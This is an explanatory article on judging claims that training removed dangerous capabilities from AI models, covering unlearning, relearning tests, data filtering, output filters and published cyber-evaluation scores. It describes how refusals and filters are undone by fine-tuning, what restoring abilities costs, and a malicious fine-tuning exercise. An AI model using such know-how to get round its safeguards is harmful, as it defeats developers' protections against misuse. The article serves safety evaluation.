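The models treated with gradient ascent and gradient difference recovered almost nothing. Their general accuracy shows that the damage was broad and lasting, so their failure to relearn is not evidence that these methods removed hazardous knowledge in particular. A tester who looked only at the hazardous questions could mistake this damage for erasure of that knowledge.

Recovery can also be misleading when the removal method has broken the model. Gradient ascent lowered the general accuracy of Zephyr-7B, another language model, from 60.4% to 26.3%. Retraining then raised its average accuracy on the hazardous questions from 24.5% to about 41%. Since the model could hardly answer questions on any subject beforehand, retraining must have repaired some of its general ability to answer. The gain therefore reflects both that repair and any return of hazardous knowledge it made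 possible. Gradient difference left the same model with almost the same scores as gradient ascent, but retraining then raised the hazardous average by only 0.3 points.

Retraining might bring back hazardous answers by repairing general damage to the model. Testers can check for this by reporting general accuracy before and after retraining. For RMU on Llama 3.1 8B, general accuracy stayed at about 65% throughout, so a general repair can't explain why the hazardous answers came back.

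#### Measuring where the model changed

TRIAGE also tries to detect how an unlearning method has changed a model without retraining it. For each weight $\theta_i$, it measures how sensitive the model's error on a collection of texts $C$ is to that weight:

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

where $L(x)$ is the error on text $x$ and $|C|$ is the number of texts. Ataee and Triantafillou calculated these sensitivities before and after unlearning and expressed the overall change as a percentage of the original values. They did this for the hazardous text, for text on neighbouring subjects that the model should keep, and for Wikipedia articles.

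On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU changed the sensitivities by 7.1% for hazardous text, 6.0% for neighbouring text and 0.2% for Wikipedia. It had little effect on ordinary text, but affected neighbouring text almost as much as hazardous text. Gradient ascent changed the sensitivities by 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3% respectively, so it affected ordinary text most.

Across the 11 versions of this model that Ataee and Triantafillou retrained, a larger change in sensitivity for hazardous text was associated with more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65). They don't treat this as a way to certify removal, because sensitivity can change when knowledge is hidden as well as when it is deleted. The correlation may also arise because methods that changed the model more had lowered its score more, leaving more to recover. The change for Wikipedia text is more useful, since testers can use it to detect when a model that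 resists retraining has collapsed.

A small change to the weights is also ambiguous. Ataee and Triantafillou distinguish unlearning a concept from *untraining*, which removes only the influence of particular examples. Untraining invented biographies that a model learned through brief fine-tuning may require hardly any change to the weights. Removing knowledge that a model learned from across its pretraining data should require much more, so a method that barely changes the weights in that case has probably failed.

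### Preventing an ability from forming

Developers can instead remove hazardous text before pretraining, which is called *data filtering*. A filtered model has no latent hazardous knowledge to recover, as long as the filter catches everything and the model can't infer the missing knowledge from the remaining text.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. On a test of harmful capabilities, the models' margin above random guessing fell by 33%, while useful abilities survived. If an unfiltered model scored 55% on a test where guessing gives 25%, a reduction of that size would leave it at 45%, still well above chance.

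Filtering whole documents also discards the harmless text in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for an unwanted ability. This reduced the ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, over a hundredfold range of scale.

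#### How long filtering lasts in language models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares how well the different approaches resist reversal. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo most safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues needed up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, to recover the lost performance in a language model with 6.9 billion weights trained on filtered data.

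A filtered model also provides the naive baseline that most tests of unlearning lack, so the two figures can give a rough estimate of savings. If an unlearned model needed 300 steps and a comparable filtered one needed 10,000, savings would be 97%, which clearly counts as suppression. The step counts come from different experiments, so the exact percentage is unreliable, but the experiments would have to differ greatly to explain a gap this wide.

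Filtering comes close to meeting Google DeepMind's gold standard because restoring the ability means teaching it for the first time. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single fine-tuning run like those in the language-model experiment would cost only about $50 in computing, provided that suitable text is available. Even perfect erasure would offer no more protection than filtering, unless it also made the model harder to train.

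#### Filtering in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a test on protein language models. These models learn by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in protein sequences. Developers usually release the models openly, so safeguards have to work even against people who have the weights.

The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on all the data and others on data without viral proteins. The widest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins. Each model trained for 150,000 steps on about 315 billion tokens, whether or not its data was filtered.

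Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. For models with 650 million weights, the gap on viral proteins was 0.36 to 0.44 nats, depending on the comparison. This means the unfiltered model gave the correct amino acid roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times the probability that the filtered one did. On non-viral proteins, the difference was never more than about 1%.

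Another test measured how well the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. On viral proteins, filtering lowered the average correlation with laboratory measurements by 0.124 for models with 3 billion weights and by 0.068 for those with 650 million, but had no clear effect on smaller models. Increasing model size from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised the correlation by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore still gained some skill with viral proteins, presumably from features these share with other proteins.

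The effect of filtering varied a lot between viral families, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had made predictions of mutation effects worse. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering had more ability to remove.

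Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins raised the filtered models to the level of the unfiltered ones. The largest model needed the most computation, 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), which the researchers price at $47 to $79. The range is wide because they tested that model at only four points during fine-tuning. The two smallest models had recovered by the first test.

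| Approach | Model | Training that restored performance |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (the five methods that left the model working) | Llama 3.1 8B | 50 documents, for at least 95% of the lost accuracy |
| Filtering | Language model, 6.9 billion weights | Up to 305 million tokens, about $50 |
| Filtering | Protein model, 650 million weights | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs, about $15 |
| Filtering | Protein model, 3 billion weights | 14–24 exaFLOPs, $47–79 |

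Larger models take more computing to restore, partly because they use more for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the 650-million-parameter model needed a little over a billion tokens and the 3-billion-parameter model needed between 0.8 and 1.3 billion. Both are less than half a percent of the amount used in pretraining. A model evidently gets most of what it needs for viral proteins from learning about proteins in general, which the filter doesn't prevent.

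These costs cover only computing. An attacker would also need the data and the skill to use it, and matching an unfiltered model's predictions is still far from designing anything harmful. BioRiskEval, a set of tests from Scale AI's research group, Scale Labs, also tests how well models predict virulence, which is more directly related to the danger.

#### Keeping hazardous knowledge in a removable part

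Another approach is to train the model on all the data but direct the hazardous knowledge into a small set of weights that the developer can delete before release. One training run can then produce a full model for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. Anthropic has studied this approach using a method called GRAM, but not at the scale of leading models, and measured only how well the models predict text. Anthropic also warns that some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either GRAM or filtering to separate them.

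The restricted model may be easier to retrain than a filtered one, depending on how much hazardous knowledge ended up outside the removable weights. Comparing it with a filtered model of the same size would measure this leakage.

A developer who already has an unlearned model can also slow relearning by training a new network from random weights to imitate it, as Lee and colleagues did. The new network learns to reproduce the unlearned model's behaviour without copying the weights that held the hidden knowledge.

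### What this implies for abilities that fade by accident

Unlearning usually changes a model very little, so the fact that knowledge survives it almost whole doesn't show that training aimed at something else would leave even more. Most of the methods in Ataee and Triantafillou's comparison made 500 updates, and only to small additions to the weights. Many also include a term that holds the rest of the model in place. This term may help preserve the knowledge, since in Luo and colleagues' artificial grammar, a pull toward the old weights preserved unused representations for the whole run.

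The high recovery rates after unlearning are a poor guide to how much remains of an ability that faded early in pretraining, because training may continue for hundreds of thousands of steps without doing anything to preserve that ability. Within 1,000 steps of English training, Luo and colleagues' bilingual model lost most of its head start in relearning French, although that training was not designed to remove French.

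Deliberate removal can also hide an ability more deeply than accidental fading does. An unlearning method keeps changing the model until it fails a particular test, and relearning then has to reverse those changes. Ordinary training applies no further pressure to lower an old answer's score once that score stops affecting the loss. An ability that has recently faded might therefore be easier to restore than one a developer suppressed on purpose.

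Unlearning and fading may also involve different mechanisms. The unlearning objective created the neurons that add heavy noise to the network when they detect cybersecurity text. When in-context learning faded in Singh and colleagues' two-layer network, the first-layer heads had switched to a different function, and there was no such noise to turn off. A repair that works on unlearned models may therefore fail to restore a faded ability, even if much of the old mechanism remains.

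An experiment could connect deliberate removal with the fading that happens during ordinary training. A developer could unlearn some hazardous knowledge from a model, then continue ordinary pretraining without the hazardous text. At intervals, the developer could retrain checkpoints on the removed knowledge and compare them with a model that had the same total training but on data filtered to exclude that text. If the unlearned model's advantage in relearning shrank toward zero, ordinary training would have erased knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed.

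## Judging a report that training removed a dangerous capability

Most people who read a developer's safety report can't run an experiment like that. They have to judge the claim from what the developer has published, and the claim is often ambiguous. "The model can't help with cyberattacks" could mean that the model refuses, that a separate filter stops it, that it scored lower on a test, or that the ability is gone from its weights.

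### Four different claims

*The model refuses.* Training a model to decline harmful requests changes which requests it complies with, but may leave its abilities untouched. Evidence that a model refuses is a low rate of compliance when skilled people try to persuade it to comply. Refusal gives some protection against a user who can only type prompts, but very little against anyone who can retrain the model. Zheng and colleagues undid a Llama model's refusals with ten training examples.

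*A filter blocks it.* A filter is a separate system that reads the conversation or the model's internal activity and stops certain exchanges. Anthropic sells one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has filters on high-risk subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 is for a few trusted partners and has the relevant filters lifted. Fable 5 therefore still has the abilities that its filters block. The evidence for how well a filter works is the share of harmful requests that get through when people attack it. Someone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter.

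The claim that a model scores lower is about performance, so the tester has to switch off filters and refusals first, because they can also lower the score. The tester also needs a comparison model that had the same training without the attempt to reduce the ability. If the score is lower even under thorough prompting, the reduction protects against users who only prompt the model, including those the developer exempts from its filters. How well it protects against retraining is unknown until someone tries to retrain the model.

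A claim that the ability is gone has to be supported by evidence from relearning. The tested model should need about as much training to regain the ability as a model that never had it, the standard Google DeepMind proposed. This is the only claim that covers all three threats, but even then the protection is limited to the effort needed to teach the ability from scratch.

| Claim | User with a prompt | Customer who can fine-tune the model | Holder of the weights |
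|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Some protection | Very little | Very little |
| A filter blocks it | Good protection if the filter withstands attack | Depends on whether the filter still works on the fine-tuned model | None |
| The model scores lower | Good protection if the testers prompted it well | Unknown without retraining | Unknown without retraining |
| The ability is gone | Protection | Protection up to the cost of teaching it | Protection up to the cost of teaching it |

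The second row is uncertain for fine-tuning customers because a filter that reads a model's internal activity is built around the original model's activity. Fine-tuning can change that activity, so the developer would have to retest the filter on the customer's version.

### Claude Opus 4.7

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a language model it described as less capable at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. Anthropic said in the announcement that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to lower them relative to the model's other abilities.

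The wording is cautious and doesn't specify the method, whether it worked, or how large the effect was. Press reports were less careful. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* described the change as a deliberate scaling back of cyber capabilities, and ITPro wrote that the company had apparently "actively toned down" the model. A reader who saw only these reports could easily conclude that the capabilities had been reduced, when the company had only reported an experiment.

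Opus 4.7 also came with filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, describes them as probe-based classifiers that sort cyber requests into three groups. They block requests that are almost always malicious, such as building a computer worm, and "high risk dual use" requests, such as writing software exploits. They allow requests that are usually harmless, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Security professionals can apply for an exemption.

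The same card gives results for both models with the filters on and off:

| Test | Opus 4.7, off | Opus 4.7, on | Opus 4.8, off | Opus 4.8, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known vulnerabilities reproduced at the first attempt | 73.1% | 7.1% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| Firefox: full working exploit | 1.2% | 0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Firefox: at least partial success | 35.2% | 0% | 68.8% | 0% |

CyberGym contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities in open-source software. The model gets a general description of one and has to trigger it. In the Firefox test, the model starts from known crashes in an old version of the browser's JavaScript engine and has to turn one into an attack that copies a secret file. Each model made 250 attempts.

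Opus 4.8 appears to be the weaker of the two models on CyberGym when the filters are on, but it is the stronger one when they are off. A score measured behind a filter can therefore rank two models in the wrong order, and it is almost no evidence of what capabilities either model has in its weights.

The filters also blocked the model less completely on a third test, OSS-Fuzz, in which it must find a new flaw in up-to-date software and begin to exploit it. Opus 4.8 got as far as writing to memory it should not have access to on 18.1% of targets without filters and 4.9% with them.

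The card distinguishes the released model from a "helpful only" version without any safeguards, but it is unclear from the cyber section which one produced the scores in the "off" columns. If it was the released model with its filters off, trained refusals could have lowered those scores.

#### Comparing it with the model before

One way to look for a reduction is to compare Opus 4.7 with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, lists both models' scores from the Opus 4.7 system card. Both scored 96% on Cybench, a set of security puzzles. On CyberGym, Opus 4.7 scored 73% and Opus 4.6 scored 74%. Opus 4.7 produced full Firefox exploits 1.2% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6.

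None of these differences is evidence of a reduction. With 1,507 tasks, two equally able models could easily differ by two or three points on CyberGym. In the Firefox test, the percentages represent three successes for one model and two for the other. Opus 4.6 could hardly write full exploits, so there was almost no ability for training to remove.

The reported score for the earlier model, Opus 4.6, has also changed. hugobowne's *Section 3*, a copy of the cyber section of the Mythos Preview card, lists it at 67% on CyberGym, but a later comparison with Opus 4.7 lists it at 74%. Opus 4.7 looks clearly better than its predecessor against the first figure and very slightly worse against the second. A seven-point shift is too large to be chance, so the test conditions probably changed between the cards. The partial Firefox results for Opus 4.7 also differ, with thezvi giving 45.2% and Anthropic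 later giving 35.2%, but both are well above the 22.8% that thezvi lists for Opus 4.6.

The training may still have had some effect. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering. Writing exploits draws on many of the same skills, so the cyber scores might have been expected to rise too, but on two of the tests they hardly did. However, Cybench scores were already near the maximum, and different abilities often improve at different rates for no known reason. Determining what the efforts to reduce cyber skill achieved would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a second version trained the same way but without those efforts.

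Neither thezvi's summary nor the cyber section of the Opus 4.8 card includes such a model, or a test that retrained Opus 4.7 on cyber tasks. Anthropic does use fine-tuning to look for other abilities, and the Opus 4.8 card has a section on eliciting stealthy behaviour this way.

#### Faded, never acquired or less practised

Opus 4.7 had cyber skills, since it reproduced nearly three-quarters of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym on the first attempt. Anthropic never claimed that those skills were gone. But the model rarely managed a full exploit, and there are three possible explanations.

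The skill may have *faded*, in which case an earlier checkpoint from the same training run would have done better. The model may never have *acquired* it, in which case no checkpoint would have done well and the model would need a lot of training to learn it. Or the model may have been *less practised*, with most of the component skills but few chances to combine them. In that case, no checkpoint would have done well either, but a little training would raise the score quickly. The published scores come from finished models, so we can't tell from them which explanation is correct.

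Later models from the same company show why "less practised" is little reassurance. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, the company did not deliberately train that model on cybersecurity tasks. The model still produced full Firefox exploits in 52.4% of attempts, six times the rate of Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 on simulated attacks. In one simulation of a company network, that early version completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts.

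The lack of practice may still have had an effect. Opus 5 got some result on 79.4% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, close to Mythos 5's 80%, but produced only 4 complete exploits to Mythos 5's 13. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents this gap as the intended result of not training on offensive tasks, but it could equally come from other differences between the models. If lack of practice is the only cause, briefly training Opus 5 on exploit writing should close most of the gap. Nobody has published that test.

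### What developers promise to test

Several safety frameworks call for *elicitation*, meaning a serious attempt to bring out an ability, before a developer concludes that a model lacks it. They differ in when they require fine-tuning.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework bases the amount of testing effort on the expected attacker. Evaluators should use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available software for tool use and multi-step work. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, evaluators should also fine-tune the model. This reasoning is sound as long as the weights stay closed, but it doesn't account for theft, which would give attackers the weights of a model that nobody had tested with fine-tuning.

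Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, required evaluators to assume that attackers might steal the weights or bypass the safeguards, to test models without harmlessness training, and to consider what fine-tuning could add. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and released Opus 4.7 under version 3.1. As thezvi points out, the policy's evaluations still did not formally cover cyber risks.

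The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) lists fine-tuning among the techniques for avoiding underestimating a model's capabilities. Under the Code, developers should also elicit capabilities as well as realistic misusers could. In the *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, evaluators judge whether each failure is real or *spurious*. A refusal or a badly formatted answer is spurious, because a small amount of further training would fix it.

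These rules concern whether a model can reach a dangerous level of performance. They don't require a naive model, because for this purpose it doesn't matter whether an ability was removed, hidden or never there. A developer can therefore follow them fully and still have no evidence that its training erased anything.

### A worst-case fine-tuning test

OpenAI ran a fine-tuning test of this kind, described by Eric Wallace and colleagues in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The researchers acted as a skilled attacker with good training infrastructure and a large computing budget, and tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could.

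They first trained the model to stop refusing. For biology, they then used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They called this *malicious fine-tuning*.

In both subjects, the fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI treated these results as support for releasing the weights. The comparison with o3 is now dated because much stronger models exist, but the study's design is still good.

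The malicious fine-tuning test addresses the threat from people who hold the weights, which refusals and filters can't prevent. It also continues past the first sign of resistance, where a test with a few dozen retraining steps would stop. However, it measures how capable the model can become with a given amount of effort. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the pretraining text, and the result doesn't show how much that helped. To find out, the researchers would have had to apply the same fine-tuning to a version trained on unfiltered text.

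Low peak performance on a worst-case test can therefore justify releasing a model without showing that training removed the capability. Conversely, if a model had truly lost an ability but was capable enough in general to relearn it in a day, it would rightly count as dangerous on such a test.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer reports that training removed a model's ability to answer questions about a hazardous subject. In this invented example, accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, while scores on other subjects stayed the same. The questions have four options, so guessing gets 25% right. The model has therefore lost 40 of its 45 points above the guessing rate, or 89%.

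An outside team retrains the model until it gets 65% right. They do the same with a naive model, which needs 4,000 examples, while the tested model needs only 200:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{4{,}000 - 200}{4{,}000} = 95\%$$

The claim that training removed the capability fails because the tested model learned 20 times as fast. The developer can still accurately say that the model scores lower.

Now suppose the tested model needs 2,800 examples, so savings are 30%. If three naive models with different random seeds needed 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 examples, the savings against each would be 7%, 30% and 44%. The fastest naive model learned almost as quickly as the tested one, so with a single tested model the team can't rule out chance as the explanation. They should train more copies of both before deciding.

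The team should also look at lower accuracy targets. Suppose the tested model reaches 45% after 100 examples, while the naive models need an average of 1,000. Savings at that level are 90%. If 45% accuracy is enough to help an attacker, the team should treat the ability as suppressed.

| Examples the tested model needs to reach 65% | Savings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | The ability was suppressed |
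| 2,800 | 30% | Unclear without more seeds and other targets |
| 3,900 | 2.5% | Consistent with erasure, if the model also shows no head start at lower targets |
| Not reached after 1,000, when the team stopped | At most 75% | No verdict |

Reports are most likely to get the last row wrong. A failed recovery shows only that recovery takes more effort than the team put in. If a team retrains the model on 1,000 examples and the ability does not return, the model might still need only 1,001, about a quarter of the 4,000 that the naive model needs. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the ability was removed.

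That effort includes the number of examples and the search for good training settings, like the one Deeb and Roger made for the RepNoise model.

### When suppression is good enough

A developer might reasonably object that erasure is too strict a standard. If the weights stay closed and customers can't fine-tune the model, an attacker can only use prompts, and can't train the model on the 200 examples from which it might relearn the capability. Suppression also backs up the filter, because the model is less able to help when a request slips through or a customer has an exemption. On the invented numbers, it gets 30% of the questions right instead of 70%.

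Suppressing a dangerous capability is worthwhile, but a report should not call it removal, because the protection depends on conditions that can change after the report comes out. Someone may steal the weights, or the developer may start to offer fine-tuning. The developer may also bring the capability back by accident, since ordinary retraining on text with a similar form restored lost names in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. A developer who relies on suppression should therefore repeat the tests after each round of training and state that the claim applies only while the weights are closed.

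Calling an ability "removed" also makes it easier for a developer to believe wrongly that the ability is gone. The developer may then loosen its filters or monitoring, which would leave users with more access to the ability than they had before.

The absolute cost of restoring an ability also matters, not only the savings compared with training it from scratch. A suppressed ability that takes $1 million of training to restore would be safer than an erased one that takes $50 to train again.

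### A checklist for readers

1. Find the exact claim in the developer's own words, and decide whether it is about refusal, a filter, a lower score or removal. Press reports often turn one into another.
2. Identify who the claim is supposed to protect against. If the weights are public or likely to leak, set aside all evidence about refusals and filters.
3. Look for scores with the filters off, from a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If there are none, treat the claim as one about safeguards.
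4. Check that the model had the ability in the first place. An earlier checkpoint from the same run is the best evidence, and an older model is a weak substitute.
5. Compare the score with chance, and with a model that had the same training without the attempt at removal. Be suspicious if the score of the comparison model changes from one report to the next.
6. Check the model's general scores. If they collapsed too, the training may have broken the model instead of removing one ability.
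7. Look for a retraining test. Without one, accept at most that the model scores lower.
8. If there is one, find out how much data, computing and searching over settings it involved, and whether the same procedure could unlock an ability known to be hidden in another model.
9. Find the naive model and calculate the savings at more than one level of accuracy. If there is no naive model, fast recovery is still a warning, but slow recovery doesn't establish erasure.
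10. Work out what restoring the ability would cost in money, data and expertise, and ask whether the attacker you are worried about could afford it.
11. Check the date and the version. Any later training can change the answer, so a test of one model is weak evidence about its successor.
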